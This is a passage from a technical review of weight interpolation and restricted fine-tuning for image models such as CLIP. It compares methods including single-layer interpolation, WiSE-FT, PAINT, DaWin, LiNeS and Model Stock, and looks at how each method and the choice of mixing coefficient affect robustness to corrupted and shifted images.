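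The second disclosed problem is that Brown and colleagues' code for rewriting subtracted the average input before computing C, which the original method does not do. The calculation of v then ignores any disturbance that the average input causes, and the edit could shift the layer's output on all images alike. They suspect this made little difference, because normalization layers near the edited ones keep the averages small, but they were still checking when they revised the paper in July 2023. The mistake seems more likely to have hurt rewriting than helped it, so it probably does not explain rewriting's lead over local fine-tuning on ImageNet-C.

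The penalties may also overstate what a user who also cared about ImageNet accuracy would lose. For each edit, Brown and colleagues kept the weights with the highest accuracy on that edit's validation images. Such a user could stop training earlier or interpolate.

### The 1-LI algorithm

Single-layer interpolation, or 1-LI, is PAINT with one restriction: fine-tuning may change only one layer. The steps are:

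1. Choose a layer l and freeze all the others.
2. Fine-tune on the new task, which turns W_l into W′_l.
3. For a range of values of α, replace the layer's weights with (1 − α)W_l + αW′_l.
4. Measure each blend's accuracy on the new task and the original one, and pick an α.

Brown and colleagues used PAINT's code and default training settings, so the comparison between the two methods is closely matched. 1-LI has the practical advantage that its result can be stored as the original model plus a single extra layer. But the algorithm includes no way to choose the layer, and trying several requires fine-tuning separately for each.

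Changing only one layer does not guarantee an accurate blend, so Brown and colleagues first tried interpolation on VGG16 with the vehicles on snow. They interpolated edits made by local fine-tuning and by direct low-rank editing with rank one. In the second case, interpolation simply scales the update, since

(1 − α)W_l + α(W_l + uvᵀ) = W_l + α · uvᵀ

With both methods, accuracy on ImageNet generally fell as accuracy on the snow pictures rose. The blends traced roughly concave curves, which lay above the straight line between the original and edited models. Interpolation can therefore replace early stopping for limiting an edit, as it can for full fine-tuning.

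### Results for CLIP on digits, house numbers and driving scenes

The main test of 1-LI used CLIP ViT-L/14 and three tasks from the PAINT experiments: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and KITTI (distance to the nearest car). Brown and colleagues compared single layers with full fine-tuning followed by interpolation. They present the results as curves, which they summarize as follows:

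| Task | Accuracy on the task and on clean ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C at the same α |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full fine-tuning gives the better trade-off | Some single layers are better, only near α = 1 |
| SVHN | Full fine-tuning gives the better trade-off | Some single layers are better, only near α = 1 |
| KITTI | A single later layer can give the better trade-off | Some single layers are better at every α measured |

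The best layer to fine-tune depended on the task. On SVHN, fine-tuning an earlier layer worked better than fine-tuning a later one, but on KITTI, fine-tuning a later layer beat full fine-tuning.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C generally fell as α rose, whether one layer had changed or all of them, so the most robust model on each path was usually the original, at α = 0. Interpolation reduced the accuracy lost by learning the new task but did not raise CLIP's accuracy on corrupted images above its original level. With WiSE-FT, by contrast, average accuracy under natural shifts peaked partway along the path. This is likely because WiSE-FT fine-tunes on ImageNet, so the model learns more about the classes on which it is tested. Learning to read house numbers is unlikely to help CLIP recognise corrupted images of those classes.

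Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R and drew similar conclusions. Changing a single layer kept more accuracy than full fine-tuning for some layers and less for others.

The ImageNet-C curves combine results for the individual corruptions, which an appendix plots separately at severity 3 of 5. The main curves therefore appear to cover only that severity. They can be used to compare methods with each other, but they aren't comparable to other papers' averages over all five severities.

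### Comparing models at equal task accuracy

The ImageNet-C results compare models at the same α, but the same α does not mean the same thing for the two methods. Half of a large update across the whole encoder may teach the model more, and damage it more, than half of an update to one layer. Consider these invented accuracies:

| Method | α | New task | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
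| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 97 | 75 | 59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 98 | 65 | 47 |
| One layer | 0.5 | 88 | 75 | 59 |
| One layer | 1 | 95 | 70 | 53 |

At α = 1, the single-layer model is 6 points better on ImageNet-C than the fully fine-tuned model. But for a user who wants at least 95% on the new task, full fine-tuning at α = 0.5 is a better option because it beats the single-layer model at α = 1 in all three columns.

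Something similar probably happens with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In the PAINT experiments, the blend at α = 0.5 was almost as accurate on SVHN as the fully fine-tuned model and had lost very little accuracy on ImageNet. There is little reason to use a model near α = 1, so it hardly matters that some single layers are more robust there.

The KITTI results favor 1-LI more. Some single layer beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet-C at every α measured, and a single later layer could also give higher KITTI accuracy at the same accuracy on clean ImageNet. If the same layer did both, 1-LI was the better method for this task, but Brown and colleagues don't say whether it did.

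A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy each method keeps on corrupted images when both are equally accurate on the new task. Brown and colleagues plot these two accuracies against each other in their appendix, with one plot for each corruption, but they draw no conclusion from the plots in the text. They argue for 1-LI on ImageNet-C by comparing models at equal α, which is convincing only if the single-layer model has learned the new task about as well as the model it is compared with.

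### The claim of effective robustness

Brown and colleagues cautiously suggest that 1-LI may give models effective robustness. Accuracy under shift usually correlates with accuracy on clean images, and on MNIST and SVHN, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between the new task and clean ImageNet. They reason that if accuracy on ImageNet-C simply followed accuracy on ImageNet, full fine-tuning should also have been better on ImageNet-C at every α, but it was not better near α = 1.

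This reasoning has the same problem as before. A better trade-off means that for any single-layer blend, some fully fine-tuned blend is at least as good on both tasks, but usually at a different α. At the same α, the single-layer model can still have the higher accuracy on clean ImageNet. In the invented table, it leads by 5 points at α = 1. The ImageNet-C column there follows the formula

Acc_C = 1.2 · Acc_ImageNet − 31

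for all four models, so none of them is more robust than the others once clean accuracy is taken into account. Yet the single-layer model is ahead on ImageNet-C at α = 1, just as in the real experiment. That lead is therefore not evidence of effective robustness.

The evidence from ImageNet-R is better because Brown and colleagues make the right comparison, plotting accuracy on ImageNet-R directly against accuracy on ImageNet along the interpolation paths. They describe 1-LI's effective robustness there as "stand-out", but in the discussion they present it only as a possibility and leave it to future work. They also give no values for ρ, the measure of effective robustness that Taori and colleagues defined.

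A proper test would also have to cover the whole interpolation path, because interpolating a fully fine-tuned model changes effective robustness too. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measured this for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. For two models pre-trained on smaller image-text datasets, YFCC-15M and CC-12M, accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets rose until α = 1, but effective robustness peaked at α = 0.4 and then declined. Comparing 1-LI with full fine-tuning only near α = 1 could therefore miss the point where full fine-tuning gives the highest effective robustness.

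### Do smaller updates preserve more robustness?

*Robustness of edited neural networks*, the workshop version of Brown and colleagues' study, states in its abstract that more constrained techniques, which modify less of the model, preserve robustness best. The revised abstract says only that the loss of robustness depends on the editing algorithm and the layers chosen. This weaker claim fits the results better. Rewriting reduced robustness less than unrestricted local fine-tuning, and changing some single layers reduced it less than changing the full network. But changing other single layers gave worse results than full fine-tuning on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the update cannot be the only factor.

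The size of an update also doesn't show which layers changed. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) studied sharpness, roughly how much a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. In blends of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, overall sharpness did not reliably predict accuracy under shift, but the sharpness of certain layers did. The section "Which layers carry robustness" covers these differences between layers and surgical fine-tuning, an earlier method that trains only a chosen block of layers.

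Several later studies tested whether smaller updates are safer, though none of those described here combined single-layer interpolation with ImageNet-C. The most similar study, *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (Brown, Nizinski and colleagues, 2024), comes from the same laboratory. The researchers started with a network that uses electron microscope pictures to identify how a uranium compound was made, with 97.9% accuracy. They wanted it to work on material that had aged in heat and humidity, without getting worse on fresh samples. They compared full fine-tuning, fine-tuning one layer, and a rank-two update to one layer, and discarded any result that lowered accuracy on the original pictures by more than 1.5%.

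No fully fine-tuned model passed this test. The rank-two update generally did best, beating single-layer fine-tuning by 15% on material aged for 43 days and by 44% on material aged for 54 days. Even when the researchers allowed a drop of up to 7%, the two restricted methods tended to do better than full fine-tuning. The gains were modest for every method when the change was a different microscope instead of older material.

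These results favour smaller updates only over full fine-tuning without interpolation. Interpolating between a fully fine-tuned model and the original might have produced a model that met the 1.5% limit and still recognised the aged material.

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did include interpolation, in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 pictures from each ImageNet class, either changing all the weights of the image encoder or using methods that train only a small number of parameters. Unlike 1-LI, these methods typically make small changes throughout the network. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. These are some of the accuracies before interpolation:

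| What fine-tuning trains | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.0 | 42.5 |
| Only the bias terms (constants added within layers) | 75.3 | 55.4 |
| Only the normalization layers | 74.8 | 55.9 |
| Low-rank additions (LoRA) | 76.6 | 55.9 |
| Small inserted modules (Houlsby adapters) | 75.0 | 56.9 |

The restricted methods match full fine-tuning on ImageNet and beat it by about 13 points under distribution shift. How tightly they restrict the update seems to matter much less, since adapters insert new modules and still do slightly better than training the bias terms alone.

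Part of the 13-point gap may exist because the fully fine-tuned model here was unusually poor. Wortsman and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same version of CLIP on all of ImageNet, and their model averaged about 54.9% on these four test sets, close to the scores of the restricted methods here.

Mai and colleagues then interpolated between each fine-tuned model and the original. This improved the restricted methods on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but it improved full fine-tuning enough to overtake them on both. For natural shifts, a small update is therefore a partial substitute for interpolation, and interpolating from a large update can give a better model. The same pattern appeared in the 1-LI experiments on MNIST and SVHN, where full fine-tuning did worse on ImageNet-C near α = 1 but gave the better trade-off on clean images.

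Small edits may also fix too little. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*. They corrected a ViT-B/16 using one misclassified picture at a time, such as a volleyball that the model had labelled a basketball. They then measured generalization, which is accuracy on similar pictures that the edit did not use, and locality, which is accuracy on unrelated pictures. To test locality, they chose 2,071 borderline cases from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where a small disturbance is most likely to change the prediction.

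Most methods corrected the single picture almost every time, but it was hard to get both high generalization and high locality. LoRA preserved accuracy on the unrelated pictures but did poorly on the similar ones. Yang and colleagues' method uses a second network to choose which weights to change. As they reduced the share of the model's weights it changed from 12.4% to 0.83%, locality improved but generalization got worse.

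They also compared these choices with random ones. When they chose fewer than 1.65% of the weights, random choices gave significantly worse results than the second network's, so edits of the same size can differ a good deal in how well they work.

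## Choosing the mixing coefficient and its cost on ImageNet-C

Interpolating between an original and a fine-tuned model requires choosing α. The training loss is a poor guide because it is usually lowest at or near α = 1, where the model has learned the most about the fine-tuning images and may have lost the most accuracy on other images. Trying a value takes little compute, but the user still has to decide which images to test the interpolated models on.

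### A fixed default or a search on held-out images

The simplest rule is to use α = 0.5 without searching, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend to users who know nothing special about their images. On seven datasets, including ImageNet, cars and textures, choosing the best α for each test set improved accuracy over 0.5 by at most 0.6 percentage points. They leave finding the best α for a particular shift to future work. The default is less safe with weaker original models. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, a small CLIP model was less accurate with α = 0.5 than with plain fine-tuning.

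PAINT searches instead. Ilharco and colleagues test each blend on held-out images from the patching task and from one supported task, and take the α with the highest average accuracy,

J(α) = ½[P(α) + S(α)]

where P is accuracy on the patching task and S accuracy on the supported task. A point gained on the new task therefore makes up for a point lost on the old one. Users who disagree can change the weights, or set a limit on how much accuracy the old task may lose.

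The rule uses a supported task to represent everything else the model can do. This worked well in the PAINT experiments, where choosing α with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 or STL-10 instead of ImageNet gave similar values and hardly lowered the combined accuracy. But all five datasets consist of ordinary, uncorrupted images, so the similar values are no evidence that the same α would suit blurred or noisy images.

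### Choosing α on the test benchmarks

Some researchers choose α using the same benchmarks on which they report results. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, the June 2026 paper on fashion product search, does this and defends the practice. It tries ten values of α on three benchmarks, compares each blend with rival models, and selects α = 0.4 because its smallest lead over those models is the largest.

The paper argues that this is standard practice for WiSE-FT, and that choosing one number to interpolate between two fixed models leaves little room for overfitting. The first claim is doubtful, because when Wortsman and colleagues reported results for the best α on each test set, they labelled them as such and included the results for α = 0.5 alongside them.

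The second part is mostly right about random error. Neighbouring blends make similar predictions, so the best of ten blends owes less to luck than the best of ten unrelated models would. But some of the leads are very small. On Fashion200k, the main test of how well the model handles other shops' products, it finds 28.6% of the relevant products in its top ten results, and the next-best model finds 28.3%. Choosing α on the test data could account for a difference that small.

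Two of the three benchmarks are meant to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar catalogues. Even if luck played no part, using them to set α would defeat that purpose, because a shop with a new catalogue would have to choose α without knowing the results.

The paper's own sweep provides a better defence. Every α from 0.3 to 0.6 beat all the baselines, and Wortsman and colleagues had recommended α = 0.5 five years earlier. Reporting the model at that value would have kept the lead without using the test data to choose α.

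### How corrupted images change the best α

Here are invented accuracies for a CLIP model fine-tuned on a new task. ImageNet-C accuracy falls as α rises, as it generally did when Brown and colleagues interpolated single layers.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task, P | 40 | 70 | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| Clean ImageNet, S | 75 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 64 |
| ImageNet-C, C | 60 | 60 | 57 | 44 | 30 |
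| ½(P + S) | 57.5 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 |

PAINT's rule gives a mixing coefficient of α = 0.75. Compared with α = 0.5, this gains 6 points on the new task and loses 3 on clean ImageNet. It also loses 13 points on ImageNet-C, but the rule's formula does not include ImageNet-C performance.

Now suppose that a fraction q of the ImageNet-type pictures the model will meet are corrupted. The objective becomes

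J_q(α) = ½P(α) + ½[(1 − q)S(α) + qC(α)]

At α = 0.75 this equals 83 − 14q, and at α = 0.5 it equals 81.5 − 9q. The two are equal at q = 0.3, so α = 0.5 is better if more than 30% of the pictures are corrupted. Limiting the loss to one point on each version of ImageNet requires lowering α to 0.25, which gives 70% on the new task instead of 94%.

A rule based on clean accuracy does not account for losses on corrupted images. A second model could have the same first two rows but ImageNet-C accuracies of 60, 60, 59, 57 and 50. PAINT's rule would again give α = 0.75, even though the second model loses 3 points on corrupted images at that α and the first loses 16.

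The remedy is to include corrupted images in the search for α, but choosing α on ImageNet-C and then reporting ImageNet-C results would repeat the mistake of the fashion paper. One way to avoid this is to apply Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions, one from each family, to photographs outside the ImageNet validation set. This keeps the 15 standard corruptions for the final test and avoids running all of ImageNet-C for every value of α.

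### ImageNet-C accuracy before and after averaging

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB ("robustness inheritance benchmark"), which measures how fine-tuning affects robustness. It uses eight variants of ImageNet: the five natural shifts described earlier, ImageNet-C, and two sets of computer-restyled ImageNet validation photographs, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. The researchers fine-tune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each variant. All eight show ImageNet classes, so the experiments are closer to WiSE-FT than to PAINT.

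One of the models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scores 80.3% on clean ImageNet and an average of 46.6% on ImageNet-C across the 15 corruptions and five severities. The table gives its ImageNet-C accuracy after 10 epochs of fine-tuning on each of the other variants.

| Fine-tuned on | Fine-tuned model | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
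| ImageNet-A | 46.3 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 43.7 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| ObjectNet | 41.8 | 46.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 31.9 | 42.8 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.3 | 41.5 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 16.3 | 41.8 | 28.9 |

The loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on new photographs in the style of ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) caused no loss, while fine-tuning on black-and-white sketches halved the accuracy. ImageNet-Drawing caused the largest loss, even though ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of the photographs from which the drawings were made, which should have helped the model.

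Interpolating at α = 0.5 improved on the fine-tuned model in every case. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, the interpolated model was 0.2 to 2.7 points better on ImageNet-C than the original model. After fine-tuning on the other three datasets, it was still 3.8 to 5.1 points worse, so α = 0.5 was too high to keep all of the original robustness.

A smaller α would probably have kept more of it, but less of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. On the sketches used for fine-tuning, accuracy was 28.4% for the original model, 56.7% for the blend and 96.2% for the fine-tuned model. The last two figures are inflated because they were measured on training images, but they show how much of the gain was already lost at α = 0.5.

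The last column of the table averages the original model with three fine-tuned ones. One had plain fine-tuning, and the other two had elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting, the penalties against forgetting that Ilharco and colleagues compared with PAINT. This was no better than WiSE-FT on ImageNet-C for any of the seven datasets, and after fine-tuning on drawings it was 12.9 points worse. One likely reason is in the weights. With a quarter for each model,

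¼(θ₀ + θ_a + θ_b + θ_c) = θ₀ + ¾[⅓(θ_a + θ_b + θ_c) − θ₀]

where θ₀ is the original model and θ_a, θ_b and θ_c are the fine-tuned ones. This is the same as moving to α = 0.75 on the line toward the mean of the three. The extra models also brought little robustness of their own in this case. After fine-tuning on drawings, the two models with penalties scored 7.5% and 12.3% on ImageNet-C, even lower than the plain one.

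Other networks show a similar pattern, though the size of the accuracy loss varies. A ResNet-18 started at 31.7% on ImageNet-C, fell to between 15.1% and 29.9% after fine-tuning, and reached 28.8% to 33.6% with WiSE-FT. (The paper labels these figures as a second set for ResNet-50, but the starting accuracy matches the one it gives elsewhere for ResNet-18.) A large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, started at 72.2%. Its blends at α = 0.5 scored between 71.5% and 76.8%, so the worst was only 0.7 points below the original model.

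### Which corruptions the blend recovers from

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large differences, so the next table shows the ResNet-50 results by corruption family for the original model, three fine-tuned models and their blends. The figures are means of accuracies rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
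| ImageNet-R, fine-tuned | 38 | 35 | 51 | 49 |
| ImageNet-R, α = 0.5 | 43 | 41 | 56 | 56 |
| Sketch, fine-tuned | 18 | 14 | 32 | 27 |
| Sketch, α = 0.5 | 39 | 33 | 48 | 46 |
| Drawing, fine-tuned | 21 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| Drawing, α = 0.5 | 40 | 28 | 52 | 47 |

Even after fine-tuning on sketches or drawings, the blends regain all the accuracy lost on noisy images, but not all the accuracy lost on blurred ones. The model fine-tuned on drawings classified almost no blurred photographs correctly, and its blend is still 10 points less accurate on them than the original model. Sketches and drawings consist mostly of sharp lines, so a model trained on them may depend on edges that blur removes, though Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

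The changes in accuracy vary even more across individual corruptions. The sketch model's accuracy fell from 57% to 23% on images with reduced contrast, and interpolation brought it back only to 41%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, however, raised accuracy on images seen through frosted glass from 27% to 33%, although it lowered the average across corruptions.

The best α therefore depends on which corruptions matter. Blending the original and sketch models at α = 0.5 did not reduce accuracy on noisy pictures, such as those a camera takes in dim light, but it reduced accuracy on defocus blur from 41% to 33%. A smaller α would be worth trying for a camera that is often out of focus.

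### Clean accuracy as a guide to corruption losses

The ResNet-50 results also show that accuracy can rise on clean ImageNet while falling on ImageNet-C. With WiSE-FT at α = 0.5, clean ImageNet accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points across the eight fine-tuning datasets. On ImageNet-C, the seven blends in the first table average 45.6%, 1.0 point below the original model. The clean average is probably a little too high, because three of the eight datasets consist of altered ImageNet validation photographs. But judged by clean ImageNet accuracy alone, these blends would have counted as an improvement on the original.

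In a more extreme case, Hwang and colleagues took a CLIP ViT-B/16 already fine-tuned on ImageNet and fine-tuned it again on the clean ImageNet validation set. Its accuracy on those photographs rose from 85.3% to 99.9%, but its accuracy on corrupted copies of them, such as blurred versions, fell from 62.6% to 45.7%.

Testing on clean images that were new to the model could have exposed this general collapse, since accuracy on ImageNet-V2 also fell, from 75.7% to 59.9%. Such a test would not expose a loss confined to corrupted images.

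### How the best α depends on the model and its training

ImageNet-RIB summarizes each model in one number. For fine-tuning on dataset i, the robustness improvement is the average change in accuracy on the other seven,

RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} [Acc_j(fine-tuned on i) − Acc_j(original)]

and the mean of this over all eight choices of i is called mRI. Hwang and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their main comparison, because they consider it unfair to tune WiSE-FT on the test results when the other methods get no such help. They then run the search separately, in steps of 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.9, to see how much it would change. These are the results for ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining. All of them had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

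| Pretraining data | mRI at α = 0.5 | Best mRI | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, strong augmentation | +3.6 | +4.7 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-21K | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, strong augmentation | +1.7 | +2.3 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs (CLIP) | −18.1 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| LAION-2B image-text pairs (CLIP) | −21.6 | −2.4 | 0.1 |

(Hwang and colleagues use α for the share of the original model, so the last column is one minus their value.)

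For the first three models, the default coefficient scores within about a point of the best one. For the two CLIP models, searching for a better coefficient improves the score by 16.5 and 19.2 points. The choice of coefficient can therefore matter a lot, although it mattered little for the fashion model because that model's results changed slowly between α = 0.3 and α = 0.6.

The best α, 0.1, is also the smallest value in the search. At α = 0 the model is unchanged and mRI is exactly zero, which is higher than both −1.6 and −2.4. By this measure, the CLIP models are best left unchanged. That doesn't help someone who needs the new task, because mRI leaves out accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. A rule for choosing α has to include performance on the new task as well as performance elsewhere, as PAINT's does.

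Much of CLIP's loss of robustness came from how Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it. Their main experiments use stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a common setting for ImageNet classifiers. When they switched to AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, similar to the settings in the WiSE-FT experiments, the mRI of the plainly fine-tuned LAION-2B model improved from −38.1 to −4.8. The model still learned its fine-tuning images almost perfectly. When fine-tuning reduces robustness this little, there is much less reason to choose an α as small as 0.1. An α that is safe after one training run can be harmful after another, so it makes little sense to copy a value from a paper that used different settings.

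The amount of fine-tuning data matters too. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a zero-shot LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training set, and the smaller subsets reduced accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift. WiSE-FT's default mixing coefficient comes mainly from experiments on the full training set, which has over a million images, while several ImageNet-RIB datasets have only thousands.

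Interpolation sometimes produces a model that is worse than both the original and the fine-tuned one. For OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, used with its zero-shot classifier, the mRI was zero for the original model, −24.1 after plain fine-tuning, and −29.1 for the blend at α = 0.5. This is what one would expect if accuracy dips along the line between the two sets of weights. A user would notice such a dip by testing a few values of α on held-out images instead of relying on the default.

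### A separate coefficient for each image

All these rules apply one α to every image. In the invented example, accuracy is highest at α = 1 on the new task and at 0.25 or below on corrupted ImageNet images, so any single value is a compromise. *DaWin* (2024) avoids this by choosing α separately for each image at test time, without further training.

The method needs to know which of the two models to trust on a given image. The ideal measure would be the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that a model gives to the correct class y. This requires the correct label, which nobody has at test time. *DaWin* uses the entropy of the model's prediction instead,

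H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it over many. The paper finds a strong correlation between entropy and cross-entropy, so a confident model is usually also the better one.

The ratio of the two models' entropies then determines the mixing coefficient. A simple formula of this type is

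α(x) = H₀(x) / [H₀(x) + H₁(x)]

with H₀ for the original model and H₁ for the fine-tuned one. Suppose that, for a blurred photograph of a dog, the original model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropies are 0.39 and 1.09, so α = 0.39/1.48 ≈ 0.27, and the blend stays close to the original model. For a picture from the new task, the fine-tuned model should be the more confident one and α would be larger.

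The coefficients need no tuning on held-out data. If all the test images are available in advance, *DaWin* can correct unstable estimates with an offset for each domain (a group of images from the same source). This option would not suit a system that has to classify images as they arrive.

*DaWin* aims to do better than choosing the more suitable of the two models for each image. It bases this on the "entropy valley" hypothesis that blends have lower entropy than either model alone. Its measurements support this on average, and its per-image blends have even lower entropy than blends with one fixed α. But low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that their fine-tuned CLIP model made confident errors on ImageNet-A, and on images like these, an entropy ratio could move the blend toward the wrong model.

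The same risk applies to ImageNet-C. *DaWin* should protect the original model's robustness on blurred pictures if fine-tuning makes the model less confident on them as well as less accurate, but the per-image α offers no protection if the model stays just as confident. One could check this beforehand by comparing the two models' entropies on corrupted images with known labels.

Choosing α separately for each image also takes more computation than using one fixed α. A direct implementation runs the original and fine-tuned models to get their entropies, computes a new set of weights, and then runs the blended model. That is three forward passes instead of one, and one more than averaging the two models' outputs would take. Both sets of weights have to stay in memory, and images with different coefficients cannot share a batch. Giving the same α to groups of images with similar coefficients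 would reduce the computation needed to build and run the blends, but every image would still have to go through both the original and fine-tuned models first.

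## Separate coefficients for layers and directions

WiSE-FT and PAINT multiply the update of every weight by the same α. *DaWin* changes α from image to image but still applies a single value to the whole network. A single value may be too coarse because it cannot keep a useful change from fine-tuning in one layer while undoing a harmful one in another.

The natural generalization is to give each layer its own coefficient,

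W_l = W_l⁰ + α_l · ΔW_l

where W_l⁰ stands for the original weights of layer l and ΔW_l for its weight update. WiSE-FT is the case where all the α_l are equal. (1-LI is different, because it fine-tunes only one layer in the first place.) Searching for the best combination is not feasible. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has 12 transformer blocks, each a group of layers, and trying ten values for each block would mean testing 10¹² models. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that set the coefficients without a search.

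### LiNeS: scaling by depth

The simplest rule uses only a layer's position. Early layers tend to hold general features that many tasks share, and later layers more specialized ones, so Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, shrink the early updates most. In a network with L blocks, block l keeps a fraction

λ_l = a + b · (l − 1)/(L − 1)

of its update. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the first of 12 blocks keeps a tenth of its update, the sixth about half, and the last all of it.

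Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 separately on eight of PAINT's nine patching tasks, leaving out KITTI. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the model's own task from 48.3% to 90.5% and lowered it on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%. LiNeS brought accuracy on the other seven back to 48.0% and lowered it on the model's own task by only 0.2 points. For each model, the researchers set b = 1 − a and chose the a that best balanced accuracy on its own task with accuracy on the other seven. Shrinking the late layers instead gave lower accuracy on both.

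These figures compare LiNeS with the plain fine-tuned model, so they don't separate the effect of scaling by depth from that of simply shrinking the update. A better test of depth comes from model soups, which average many models fine-tuned with different settings. Wang and colleagues averaged 70 versions of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet and got 79.99% accuracy. Rescaling the averaged update by one constant raised this to 80.17%, and rescaling it by depth raised it to 80.47%. Both rescaling methods tune a single number, so depth seems to matter, but it adds only 0.3 points.

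They also applied LiNeS to each of the 70 models separately, with a = b = 0.5. On average, this improved accuracy on ImageNet and under the five natural shifts. Interpolating between the edited models and the original then gave better combinations of the two accuracies than WiSE-FT on all five shifts.

The rule also helps with merging tasks. When Wang and colleagues added up the updates from the eight small tasks, scaling the sum by depth instead of by a constant raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 74.2% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.0% to 86.5% for ViT-L/14. Two methods that learn each layer's coefficient by gradient descent also produced larger coefficients in later layers for ViT-B/32. Increasing the coefficient linearly with depth is therefore a reasonable guess, at least for merging these tasks.

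### Model Stock: agreement between two fine-tuned models

Another rule, from *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024), compares two fine-tuned copies of the same original model. The paper found that models performed better the closer their weights were to the centre of the region in which fine-tuned models lie. Model Stock estimates this centre from the two copies, while a model soup approaches it by averaging dozens of models.

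Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the two models' updates for a layer, and φ the angle between them. If the updates point the same way, cos φ = 1, and if they are perpendicular, cos φ = 0. The merged layer is

W = W₀ + t · ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂), where t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

The layer keeps two thirds of the average update when cos φ = 0.5 and one third when cos φ = 0.2. When the updates are perpendicular, it returns to the original weights.

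One can derive the formula by treating each update as a shared part plus noise. Suppose both updates have length 1, and the noise in each is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other's noise. The shared part then has a squared length of cos φ, and the noise 1 − cos φ. Averaging the two updates halves the squared length of the noise, which leaves a total of

cos φ + ½(1 − cos φ) = ½(1 + cos φ)

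The multiple of this average that comes closest to the shared part is cos φ divided by ½(1 + cos φ), which is t.

However, the two models' updates can agree on features that are not robust. If both models learned to recognise cows by green pasture, Model Stock would keep that shared change. This may be why, in the earlier comparison of methods for ViT-B/16, Model Stock had the highest accuracy on ImageNet and the lowest under shift.

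The choice of models also matters. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, applied Model Stock to all 2,415 pairs from the same 70 models. Many merged models were worse than the better member of the pair on both ImageNet and the natural shifts. Merging improved results on both for only some pairs. The researchers describe these pairs as well aligned, but they show the layer-by-layer angles for just one good pair and one bad one. In a second experiment, which supports their explanation, they built a soup by adding only models whose updates pointed in a similar direction to those already in it. It did about as well as a soup chosen by validation accuracy.

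### Limiting how far each layer moves

LiNeS and Model Stock edit models after training. Other methods keep each layer near its original weights during training. The oldest of these, L2-SP, uses the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² from the WiSE-FT comparisons, with one strength λ for the whole network.

TPGM and its successor FTP, both from 2023, replace the penalty with a hard limit that can differ between layers. If a layer has moved further than its permitted radius r_l, the method pulls it straight back to that distance. This is interpolation with

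α_l = r_l / ‖ΔW_l‖

For example, a layer with a radius of 2 that has moved a distance of 5 gets α_l = 0.4. A layer within its radius keeps its whole update. TPGM learns the radii from validation images, while FTP saves computation by learning them from the training images of the previous step.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that these methods are slow and often hold the weights too tightly for the model to learn the new task well. Their own method, DiGraP, looks at the direction of each training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss for one layer, and d the layer's displacement from its original weights. Training moves the weights along −g. If g · d is negative, that step would carry the layer further away, and DiGraP replaces g with

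g − ω · (g · d / ‖d‖²) · d

This removes all outward movement and leaves the sideways part when ω = 1, and changes nothing when ω = 0. Each layer starts at ω = 0 so that it can first adapt to the task, and training then adjusts ω.

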